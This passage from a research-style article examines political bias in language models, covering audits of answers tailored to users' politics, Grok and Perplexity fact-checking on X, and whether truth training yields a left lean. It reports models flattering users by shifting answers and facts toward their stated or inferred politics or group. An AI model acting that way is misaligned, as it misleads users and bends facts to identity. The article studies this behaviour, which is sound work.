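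Other results from the follow-up are harder to reconcile with the explanation that the models lean left mainly because they tailor their answers to a presumed academic asker. When the models described the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or similar figure, but the average political position was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. Describing the asker as "an ordinary American" or a retiree moved the answers away from the Democrats by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. If the explanation were right, the ordinary American and retiree descriptions should have removed more of the lean, unless the models also associate ordinary Americans with a preference for left-leaning answers.

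The experiment shows that models adapt their answers strongly to an asker's stated politics, but it doesn't show how much of their usual left lean comes from guessing who is asking.

### Cues from conversation

People seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot as party members. In a preregistered experiment covering six AI systems and 7,500 conversations, Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had scripted users reveal their views over several messages before asking a question. On an abortion scale from 0 ("illegal in all cases") to 10 ("legal in all cases"), GPT-5.5's average position ranged from 8.40 with liberal users to 4.82 with strongly conservative ones.

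Claude Opus 4.8 differed mainly in which users it took a position with. It took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but refused to take one in 97% of its answers to everyone else. Timoneda counted any answer that endorsed neither side as a refusal, even if it described both. A tester who scored refusals as neutral would have missed most of this difference.

The shifts also depended on the subject. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position whoever was asking, while Grok 4.3 accommodated climate sceptics the most. A model that shifts a lot on contested questions therefore won't necessarily change its account of settled facts.

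Some models may also change their answers in response to less obvious cues about the asker. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, put real people's earlier chatbot conversations before factual yes-or-no questions on politically charged topics. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B more often gave answers that fitted a conservative outlook after conversations with older people, and a liberal one after conversations with younger people. Kearney and colleagues attribute this to how people write, but the conversations also differed in subject, so writing style wasn't the only thing that changed.

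A test with one type of cue can miss a model's reaction to another. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separately varied a description of the user's political group and an opinion expressed by the user. Across 13 models, those that reacted most to the group tended to react least to the opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5 moved strongly towards the views typical of the user's group but slightly away from the user's expressed opinions. A test that used only opinions would have missed its sycophancy towards the user's group.

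### ChatGPT users in the 2026 midterms

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes a Princeton audit of ChatGPT's answers in people's own accounts. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races. Each participant's account sent the same election questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, blind to the memory setting, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

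Repeating each setting showed how much answers varied by chance. Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Memory also moved answers towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The judges found only two outright recommendations in 576 ChatGPT answers to requests for voting advice.

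These average effects are far smaller than the shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found, but the audits used different models. In this one, ChatGPT also had to infer the participants' politics, and many of the questions were requests for information instead of opinions. Switching memory off doesn't make an account anonymous, because ChatGPT often still has access to the user's name and approximate location.

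A small average can also hide large individual changes. For one Democrat in Michigan, the judges rated the answer 0 without memory and −3 with it. For a Republican in Ohio, the rating changed from −1.5 to 0, a shift towards the user's party but also towards neutrality. The ratings don't show whether either answer became less accurate. The researchers call the results preliminary and say the numbers may change as they refine their methods.

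### When the speaker's identity is evidence

A swap test shows that a label changed the verdict, but not that the change was wrong. If some speakers are more reliable than others, a judge who considers the source can be more accurate. The standard rule for updating a probability shows why:

odds that the claim is true = odds based on the speaker × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the strength is a fairly weak 2. If 80% of a speaker's past claims were true, the odds that the new claim is true rise from 4 to 8, an 89% chance. If only 30% were true, the odds rise from 3/7 to 6/7, a 46% chance. A judge who accepts any claim with a chance above 50% would accept it from the first speaker and reject it from the second. With evidence of strength 50, the chances would be 99.5% and 96%,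 so the judge would accept the claim from both.

One argument for using this information is that ignoring it means accepting more falsehoods and rejecting more truths. The same reasoning justifies choosing thresholds that minimise errors when one side's claims are more often true.

The opposing argument is that a true claim is no less true when its speaker belongs to an unreliable group. According to AlDahoul and Zaki, doubting a claim because of who makes it is a form of what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls *testimonial injustice*. The harm can also perpetuate itself. If a model sends one group's posts to fact-checkers more often, the fact-checkers will find more of that group's falsehoods, which seems to justify checking the group even more.

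A speaker's own record is easier to defend as evidence than their membership in a group. The record describes what that person has done, and they can improve it, whereas members of a party or occupation can't control what the others say. A record is still imperfect evidence, because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and someone who is careless about crime statistics may be careful about taxes.

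The group also becomes less informative as the judge learns more about the individual. A simple estimate combines the two:

estimated reliability = (k × group average + speaker's true claims) / (k + speaker's checked claims)

The number k sets how much weight the group average gets, and it should be small if members differ widely in accuracy. Suppose k is 10 and 40% of the group's claims are true. The estimate is 40% for a member with no record, but 85% for one who made 90 true claims out of 100. Someone who is new to public life and has had no chance to build a record therefore gets a low estimate solely because of other members' false claims.

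Models don't always give priority to information about the individual. Fu and colleagues tested some models with a user from a group called "Committed Conservatives" who expressed a left-leaning opinion. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right on a scale from −10 to +10, toward the group's usual view rather than the user's. The AI judges agreed less in such cases, so the exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a group's position can be statistically valid, but warn that relying on the prediction ignores differences between individuals.

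A tester can separate the effect of a speaker's party from that of the speaker's record by varying the two independently. The tester would attribute each claim to a reliable Democrat, an unreliable Democrat, a reliable Republican and an unreliable Republican, with equally detailed records for both parties. A model that uses records fairly should rate claims from the unreliable speakers as less credible, by about the same amount in each party. If it still rates one party's claims as less credible when the records are long and identical, the speakers' reliability is a poor explanation for the difference.

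Whether a model should use group membership when there is no record depends on the task. Someone who has to make a quick guess might reasonably use whatever predicts the truth. A fact-checker that publishes verdicts has a stronger reason to ignore group membership, because readers expect verdicts to rest on evidence about the claim, and the fact-checker can usually look for more evidence.

### What swaps can miss

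Swapping speakers can't detect skew in how a model treats the content of a claim. Suppose a model rejects 30% of true claims that help party B and 10% of those that help party A, whoever posts them. Changing the poster's party wouldn't change its verdicts, so the swap test would show no gap despite the model's large viewpoint skew.

Changing the speaker label can also change what a statement means or how believable it is. "Our party balanced the budget" refers to a different party when a different politician says it. A politician who admits that their own party's policy failed may be more believable than an opponent who says the same thing, because the admission goes against the politician's interest. AlDahoul and Zaki avoided some of these problems by excluding first-person claims.

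In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, changing only the supposed author. All four agreed less when the author was "a person from China". The drop was largest in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international relations.

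DeepSeek gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person should follow the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. The label seems to have changed the task from judging the argument to judging whether the author ought to make it. That is still unequal treatment, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek rates Chinese people as less truthful. Reading the explanations behind the largest changes is useful because a tester who saw only the scores could easily be misled.

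To test for skew in the content, the tester has to change which side a claim helps. With real events, this usually changes the evidence as well, because unemployment may have fallen under one government and risen under the other. The tester could avoid this by putting invented evidence in the prompt, such as a table of unemployment figures for a fictional period. The prompt would ask whether the table supports the claim that unemployment fell under party A, and a second version would replace A with B throughout. A changed verdict would reveal skew in how the model reads the evidence in the prompt, though not in what it recalls about real governments.

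## Reading unequal verdicts on real political posts

On the social network X, anyone who doubts a post can reply to it, tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and ask whether the post is true. According to Indicator's *Grok is this true?*, this question was the most common message users sent Grok in its first six months on the platform. Grok typically answers in public within about a minute. Its verdicts are closer to everyday use than most tests because real people questioned the posts. They are also harder to interpret, because nobody balanced the posts between the two political sides or wrote an answer key beforehand.

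*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and to a similar bot from the AI company Perplexity between February and September 2025. Both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on which party's supporters are asking. It could still reflect either less accurate posts from Republican-leaning accounts or bias in the bots.

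### How often the bots agree with each other and with people

On posts that both bots rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false, and in the other 34% or so they disagreed more mildly. If we exclude the milder disagreements, the bots agreed at most 79% of the time. *Fact-check?* describes a similar result from early 2026. Excluding posts it couldn't resolve, a Perplexity model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

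Renault and colleagues also had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly less than the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. That 64.0% is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, because even a bot as good as a professional would often disagree with another professional. Grok-4 reached 64% when the researchers used the interface for software developers (the API) instead of the bot on X, according to a summary that Rand posted online. In a later version of the study, with 188 posts, three hired fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, only slightly more often than Grok-3 agreed with them (57.9%).

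Overall agreement doesn't show which party the errors hurt, and samples of this size are too small to tell. Suppose the 100 posts contained 25 true and 25 false ones from each party, and a bot accepted 80% of the true ones from both. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the parties' acceptance rates would be about 22 percentage points. With 188 posts, it would still be about 16 points.

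### How an impartial judge produces a gap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge calls 80% of true claims and 20% of false claims true, whichever side makes them. If 70% of side A's claims and 40% of side B's are true, the judge will call this many of each side's 100 claims true:

- Side A: 80% of 70 plus 20% of 30, or 56 + 6 = 62
- Side B: 80% of 40 plus 20% of 60, or 32 + 12 = 44

The judge has the same discernment (d') and threshold (c) for both sides, so the gap of 18 points involves no viewpoint skew. It is smaller than the real difference of 30 points because mistakes blur the contrast between the sides. With H for the share of true claims the judge accepts and F for the share of false ones, the relationship is:

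gap in verdicts = (H − F) × gap in the share of claims that are true

The judge's gap here is 0.6 × 30 = 18. A tester who expected an impartial judge's gap to equal the real one would wrongly conclude that this judge was lenient towards B.

Comparing how often "false" labels are wrong can also mislead. The judge labels 38 of A's claims false, and 14 of those are true, so 37% of the "false" labels on A's claims are mistakes. For B, 8 out of 56 are mistakes, or 14%. Side A could complain that its "false" labels are wrong more often, even though the judge rejects the same 20% of true claims from each side. The percentages differ because A makes fewer false claims for the judge to label correctly.

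A partisan judge could produce the same totals. If half of each side's claims were true, a judge that accepted 90% of A's true claims and 34% of its false ones, but only 70% of B's true claims and 18% of its false ones, would also accept 62% of A's claims and 44% of B's.

### What could explain the gap on X

The simplest explanation is that the Republicans' posts were less accurate. To check this, researchers would need people to judge the accuracy of a large sample of the posts without seeing the author's name or the bot's verdict. They could then compare how often each bot accepted true posts from Republicans and from Democrats, and how often it accepted false posts from each. If both rates were equal across the parties, differences in accuracy would account for the gap.

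Users' selection of posts could also produce a gap. Users of both parties more often asked about posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely to be targets, according to Rand. More requests alone wouldn't change the percentage of posts that the bots rate inaccurate, but selection matters if users pick only the most dubious posts from one party and a more ordinary mix from the other. Some users also tag Grok to mock a poster, without really doubting the claim.

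Even on the same platform, different groups can select posts from different parties for checking. X users can also request a Community Note, a correction written by other users. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites research showing that these requests disproportionately target posts by Democrats, while the volunteers who write the notes more often choose posts by Republicans. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok and found that Grok and Community Notes cover largely different posts, with the overlap concentrated among widely seen posts and requests for verification.

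The share of claims rated true can depend heavily on how the claims are selected. In *Fact-check?*, Grok rated 51.4% of the questioned posts true, excluding those it called neither true nor false. Professional fact-checkers, who choose their own claims, rated only 8% of theirs true. To measure the accuracy of each party's posts in general, researchers would have to run the bots on a random sample, including posts that nobody had questioned.

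Both bots could also be repeating mistakes from the same sources, and then their agreement would prove little. Readers usually can't trace the problem, because only 30.4% of Grok's answers in *Fact-check?* named or linked to a source, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches. Researchers could count the posts that both bots get wrong. If each bot were wrong about 20% of posts and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about only 4%. A much higher figure would suggest a common cause, although some posts may be hard for any bot. A more direct test would be to give both bots a different, fixed set of documents and check whether the gap changes.

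Finally, the bots could favor one side's views. Swapping the party of a post's author would show whether the bots react to the author, but not whether they react to the content. Researchers would therefore also have to compare equally difficult posts that help each side, keeping true and false ones separate. Most researchers would run these tests through the API, but Grok's API and X versions agreed with fact-checkers at different rates, so finding no skew in one version wouldn't necessarily mean there was none in the other.

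### Suspended accounts on Twitter

The best-developed attempt to separate these explanations concerns human moderation. Conservatives had long complained that Twitter (now X) suspended them more often because of their politics. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a 2024 study in *Nature* that examined whether conservatives had also shared more misinformation.

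Mosleh and four colleagues studied 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US presidential election, half with the hashtag #Trump2020 and half with #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded what the users had shared in the month before the election, then checked nine months later which of them Twitter had suspended. It had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

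To measure misinformation, the researchers used 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, "hyper-partisan" and "fake news" categories. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated how trustworthy each site was. By either set of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The researchers examined users' posts whether or not anyone had reported them, so selective reporting by other users couldn't have created this difference.

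The two ratios are similar, but this doesn't prove the links caused the suspensions. Twitter may have suspended many of these users for other reasons, such as harassment or running automated accounts. A direct test of political bias would compare Trump and Biden supporters who had behaved alike, much as exam analysts compare candidates of equal ability. Mosleh accepts that the study doesn't rule out bias by the platform. But the study does show that the difference in suspension rates isn't enough to establish bias, because a neutral policy against low-quality news would also have led to more suspensions in the Trump group.

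### Who decides what counts as misinformation

One objection is that "misinformation" is itself a partisan category. If journalists and fact-checkers lean left, they may distrust conservative sites for political reasons, and a study that relies on their ratings will find that conservatives share more misinformation even if they don't. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* raises this objection and explains how the study dealt with it.

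The balanced ratings came from 970 Republicans and Democrats in a nationally representative sample. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the Republicans' ratings, the Trump group still shared far more links to low-quality sites, which is hard to attribute to left-wing raters. The balanced panel also gave fairly high ratings to right-leaning outlets such as the New York Post and the Daily Mail, as well as to The New York Times and The Washington Post. Before It's News and Real News Right Now were among the lowest-rated sites.

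This is a good reply to the charge that fact-checkers' politics explain the result. It's less convincing as a measure of how many false claims each group shared, because the panels rated sites instead of claims. Someone who shared ten accurate stories from a distrusted site would score worse than someone who shared ten misleading stories from a trusted newspaper. If right-wing falsehoods appeared mostly on fringe sites and left-wing ones mostly as slanted stories in established newspapers, the method would count many more of the right-wing ones.

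Trust is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because people may distrust a site they have never heard of. Republicans in a national sample may also trust different outlets from people who campaign for Trump online. A stronger test would have Republican and balanced panels judge a random selection of the actual stories, with the site's name hidden.

The researchers found the same pattern in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023. They also cite a survey experiment in 16 countries in which conservatives shared more claims about COVID-19 that were clearly false. That evidence concerns claims, so it partly fills the gap, but someone still had to choose which claims to include. The researchers also warn that social media users don't represent the public and that the pattern may differ at other times. After the 2016 election, for example, Democrats were presumably more likely to share dubious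 explanations for Hillary Clinton's defeat.

### Community Notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined individual posts. In X's Community Notes program, a volunteer can propose a note explaining why a post is misleading, and other users vote on whether the note is helpful. X displays a note only if users who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful, a rule known as a *bridging algorithm*. Musk had justified dropping professional fact-checkers partly by accusing them of bias against Republicans, so Community Notes offered a useful comparison.

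The researchers examined 218,382 notes proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts they followed. Republicans wrote 60% of the posts on which volunteers proposed notes. They wrote 70% of the posts whose notes were rated helpful, 2.3 times as many as Democrats wrote. Simpler ways of inferring party gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

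The ratio of 2.3 is the product of two smaller ratios. Volunteers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats' posts, which could mean that more of the volunteers were Democrats. But notes on Republicans' posts were also about 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful (10.4% against 6.8%). If Democratic volunteers had been flagging Republicans indiscriminately, we would expect more weak notes on Republicans' posts and so a lower helpful rate. The higher rate is evidence against that explanation, especially since the bridging algorithm requires support from across the political divide.

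A larger number of Republican posts doesn't seem to explain the result either. In a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts, Democrats posted more than Republicans, although the Republican share had grown considerably since Musk bought the platform. This check doesn't account for how many people see each party's posts, and widely seen posts may be more likely to attract notes.

The study still can't show what share of each party's posts was false. Volunteers chose which posts to examine, and X doesn't display notes confirming that a post is accurate. *Request a Note* (2025) adds that volunteers may favour posts that are easier to check. If Republicans' misleading posts were easier to refute than Democrats', more of the notes on them would succeed even if both parties posted the same number of misleading claims.

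The results also concern the party of the person who posted a claim, which isn't always the party the claim helps. Only 35% of the posts with proposed notes were about politics. The Republican share of posts with helpful notes was highest on health, at 82%, and some of those posts may have had little to do with either party's interests.

The *Nature* study covers everything users shared from a list of sites but doesn't assess individual claims. The Community Notes study assesses individual posts, but only those that volunteers chose. Because the studies have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it more likely that Republicans on these platforms shared more misleading material in those periods, and that this explains part of the gap in the bots' verdicts.

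### Why evidence about people can't clear a model

Even conclusive evidence that human posters on one side make more false claims wouldn't show that Grok, Perplexity or any other model is impartial. In the invented example, 70% of A's claims and 40% of B's are true. If a model treated A as before but accepted only 65% of B's true claims and 15% of B's false ones, it would call 62% of A's claims and 35% of B's true, a gap of 27 points. An impartial judge that applied the model's error rates for A to both sides would produce a gap of 18 points, so the other 9 come from unequal treatment.

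Researchers also can't subtract the human results from the bots' gap. The *Nature* study counted links to distrusted sites in 2020, and the Community Notes study counted flagged posts in 2023 and 2024. Neither measured what share of the posts that users asked Grok or Perplexity about in 2025 were true.

Extending Renault and colleagues' comparison with human fact-checkers could fill this gap. Researchers would collect a large set of posts from each party with independent verdicts, preferably from a politically balanced panel, and report the bot's errors separately for true and false posts. With 400 true posts from each party and a bot that accepted about 80% of them, the margin of error for the difference in acceptance rates between the parties would fall to about 6 percentage points. That would be enough to detect a large skew, but a smaller one could go unnoticed.

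## Whether training for truth produces a political lean

One defence of a left-leaning model is that it has just learned to give true answers. Researchers can test this by training a model on true and false statements unrelated to politics, then checking whether it favours one side's political statements. If it does, the lean can't have come from political content in that training, but it could still come from text used in earlier training.

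### The 2024 experiment

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues ran this test on *reward models*, which score answers. Developers use the scores to train chatbots to produce higher-scoring answers. The usual training data reward helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so Fulay and colleagues isolated truthfulness to see whether it contributes to the left lean of chatbots.

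They first tested three existing reward models that had learned from people's preferences between answers. All three gave left-wing statements higher scores on average. They then trained their own reward models on four sets of true and false answers:

- TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you say "Bloody Mary" to a mirror three times
- FEVER, which contains claims about people, films and other subjects based on Wikipedia
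- SciQ, which contains science questions
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini, such as that orangutans are great apes

They used each dataset to train three sizes of Pythia, an open model, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size five times, on different random splits of the data.

The resulting models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic. Fulay and colleagues report telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to keep the two statements similar in style and length, although the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-wing statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size.

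The gap also varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated a general gap and an adjustment for each topic, and adding the two gives these results for the truth-trained models:

| Topic | Right-wing score minus left-wing score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The right-wing statements did better on taxation and the death penalty. In the three preference-trained models, the lean also reversed on taxation, but not on the death penalty.

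### Why a higher score isn't greater accuracy

The political statements have no labels showing which are true, and many of them couldn't be labeled that way. One pair contrasts support for a woman's right to choose an abortion with the view that abortion should be illegal, which is a disagreement about values. In another pair, the left-wing statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-wing statement is that subsidies distort the market and waste money. Both could be partly right. Scoring the left-wing statements higher therefore doesn't show that a model judges political facts more accurately or less accurately.

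The pattern across topics also fits poorly with evidence being the cause of the lean. The main factual dispute about climate change has a well-established answer that favours the left, yet the gap on that topic was less than a third of the gap on labour unions. This is only suggestive, because many statements about climate change concern policy rather than science.

Fulay and colleagues also had no measurement of the models' political lean from before the truth training, because a reward model's score comes from a layer added to the original network, and the original Pythia models had no scores to compare. They don't report training the same models on random or reversed labels either. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the lean came from learning to reward truth and how much would have appeared after any similar training.

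### Politics, style and earlier reading

Fulay and colleagues checked the truth datasets for political content by searching for political keywords and reading the matches, which made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. SciQ, for example, had 35 items about climate change, including one that attributed recent warming to human actions. They removed the political items before training, so those items can't explain the lean.

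They also tested whether style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-wing statements both used words like "not" more often, a model could learn to penalise those words. They trained a simple model that only counts words and phrases of up to three words. Its lean on the GPT-4 and Gemini facts resembled that of the Pythia models, so style may well explain the result for that dataset. They found no clear relationship on the other three datasets.

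However, a word counter can't detect every difference in style. Many of the false statements in the published FEVER samples are negative or restrictive, such as claims that Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports and that the director Blake Edwards refused to direct anything. Several of the right-wing samples are also negative, saying that a policy discourages work or wastes money. A neural network could learn that negative sentences tend to be false, then recognise negativity in words that the truth datasets never used.

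Something similar happens inside language models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. In the early layers, the classifiers mainly detected whether the sentence was affirmative or negated, but by the middle layers truth was the stronger signal. Reward models normally take their scores from the last layer, so they may be less prone to confusing a sentence's form with its truth.

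Alternatively, Pythia may have picked up the association during *pretraining*, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. If encyclopaedic or scientific writing appeared more often alongside left-wing views, truth training that rewarded statements that sound like an encyclopaedia could also raise the scores of left-wing statements.

Reward models inherit values from the pretrained models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical data. For the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma models to words about relationships. The difference narrowed early in training but took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mostly disappear. These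 values aren't the same as left and right, but the result makes it plausible that a political association could survive training on a few thousand facts. All of Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained models came from Pythia, so they could share a lean that other model families lack.

The closest recent experiment also suggests that "true" can partly mean "what this speaker would call true". Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained classifiers to detect truth from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, using only uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia, then applied them to 360 controversial statements. When Llama had no special instructions, the classifiers rated most of the liberal claims true, and one type of classifier gave those claims a median probability of 86%. That figure rose to 98% when the researchers told Llama to respond as a liberal Democrat, and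 fell well below 50% when they told it to respond as a conservative Republican.

The classifiers hadn't changed, and with one exception they stayed about as accurate on ordinary facts. So a classifier can be accurate on Wikipedia facts while how it classifies political claims depends on the role the model is playing. If Pythia's default perspective leans left, a reward model trained on neutral facts could inherit it in the same way.

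### Tracing the lean to stages of training

Fulay and colleagues set out to explain an earlier finding that models lean somewhat right after pretraining and move left during later training. More recent evidence suggests that some of the left lean is already present after pretraining.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the training documents of three open models. In the Pile, the collection used for Pythia, they found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, though about 94% of the documents were neither. For OLMo 3, the ratio was 1.8 in the main pretraining data and 6.3 in the example conversations used afterwards. OLMo 3's answers on policy already leaned the same way before this later training, which mainly strengthened them.

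Across eight policy issues, the positions in OLMo 3's training data correlated with the model's own positions at between 0.91 and 0.96. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The OLMo 3 result doesn't show that the data caused the model's positions, because the pretraining datasets of different models also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. OLMo 3's answers would probably match data it wasn't trained on almost as well. Counting left-leaning documents also doesn't show whether they are more accurate than right-leaning ones.

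The lean of a model that has only been pretrained is also hard to measure, because its answers often don't depend on the question. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that an OLMo model at this stage answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that chat models often lean further left than the pretrained models they were built from, but notes that the pretrained models' erratic answers may have hidden a lean they already had. Part of the apparent shift to the left could therefore come from chat models following instructions better.

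The format of the test also matters. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. The earlier version's continuations were often partisan, but not always for the same side. In them, abortion access was a right and Medicare for All was a disaster. The chatbot's continuations instead covered several perspectives. Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from questionnaires that don't allow a balanced answer. That could explain some of the lean, but not the results of Hall, Westwood and Grimmer, whose American raters saw a left-wing slant in chatbots' free-text answers.

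### The argument that aligned models must lean left

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean is an unavoidable result of training models to behave well. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. In practice, harmlessness means preventing harm, treating groups fairly and including everyone.
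3. Progressives give these values priority, while conservatives also emphasise loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines leave out.
4. Honesty means following the evidence and expert consensus, which people on the far right reject more often on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.
5. Models trained to be harmless and honest must therefore lean left.

Only the claim about honesty concerns truth. If it is correct, it explains a lean that comes from accuracy on particular factual questions. The claims about harm and fairness concern values, and a lean that comes from them can't be defended as accuracy. Hagendorff also cites research linking left-wing governments with lower inequality and longer lives, but even if those links are causal, deciding how much inequality matters is a value judgement.

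The honesty claim is too weak to show that an honest model must lean left. Which side the evidence favours depends on the issue, and an honest model would also correct falsehoods that are popular on the left, such as some of those in the Just Facts audit. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence that truthfulness increases the lean, and suggests scientific consensus on subjects like climate and public health as the likely reason. But Fulay and colleagues had removed such material from the training data, and they found one of the largest gaps on labour unions.

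The claim about harm is open to a different objection. Conservatives also want to prevent harm, but they often disagree with progressives about who is being harmed. An opponent of abortion thinks it harms the fetus, and a supporter of long prison sentences may think short ones harm future victims. A developer could train a model to avoid harm as either side understands it, so Hagendorff's argument works only if the developer chooses the progressive understanding, which may be common but isn't inevitable. Helpfulness plays almost no part in the argument, and could work against a progressive lean by requiring a model to serve conservative users as well as progressive ones.

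According to *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), moral intuitions predict people's politics, but few researchers have tested whether they cause a model's lean. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that one large OLMo model developed a preference for harmless options mainly when its developers trained it on preferred and rejected chat responses. Ceron and colleagues found the left-wing direction in a smaller OLMo model before that stage, so harmlessness training probably didn't create the lean, though it may strengthen it.

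Grok appears to be a counterexample. In the role-play scenarios of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, but Grok's average was slightly right of centre and not significantly different from zero. Hagendorff could reply that Grok isn't properly aligned, since xAI has promoted it as an "anti-woke" alternative. But if a model counts as aligned only when it adopts progressive values, Hagendorff's conclusion is true by definition.

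The argument is more persuasive against the idea that a model could have no values. Any rule about which requests to refuse will suit some moral outlooks better than others. Developers can still choose among those rules, and should defend their choice as a choice about values.

### Larger models and the German voting-advice test

Larger models could be both more accurate and further left without accuracy causing the lean. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) collected seven open models' answers to the 38 policy statements in the Wahl-O-Mat, the German voting-advice tool, before the 2025 federal election. It placed the parties in parliament at equal intervals from Die Linke on the left to the AfD on the right, then averaged these positions for each model, weighting each party by how closely the model's answers matched that party's. A score of 0% is the centre, and 100%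 would mean agreement only with Die Linke.

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters leaned left by 9% on average, those with 32 billion by 14%, and the largest by 22%. With only seven models, the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences, especially since the two largest were both versions of Llama. The scale is also unusual because it follows the seating order in parliament, which puts the Greens exactly in the centre.

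Even a much larger study with the same result would provide little evidence about accuracy. The Wahl-O-Mat measures opinions on whether policies are desirable, so it has no answer key. Larger models have learned more facts, but they have also learned more about which opinions go together and what kind of answer people expect from a chatbot.

Small models may also have the same lean as large ones but express it less consistently. Suppose a small model and a large one would both lean left by 30% if they always responded to the content of the statements. If the small one answers 70% of them at random, it will score about 9%, and if the large one answers 25% at random, it will score about 22%. Debevc and colleagues found a pattern like this on the Political Compass, where the share of left-leaning economic answers rose steadily with size in both the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families.

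The gap between left and right in Fulay and colleagues' experiment may also have grown with model size because of how the models scale their scores. A reward model's scale is arbitrary. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives the example of two reward models whose raw measures of occupational bias were 26.975 and 0.002, largely because they use different scales. If larger Pythia models spread all their scores more widely, the gap would widen even if their relative preference stayed the same. Dividing each gap by the spread of that model's scores would correct for differences in scale, as Fulay and colleagues did for the three existing reward models.

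### An experiment that could answer the question

A better test would replace the unlabelled political pairs with claims about settled facts, using equal numbers of true and false claims that help each side. These four sets should be equally difficult and contain equal shares of negative sentences. Researchers would ask a model to judge every claim before and after training it on non-political facts. A language model that answers "true" or "false" would suit this test better than a reward model because it can judge the claims before training as well as after.

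These invented results show two ways the training could turn out:

| | Left: true accepted | Left: false accepted | Right: true accepted | Right: false accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
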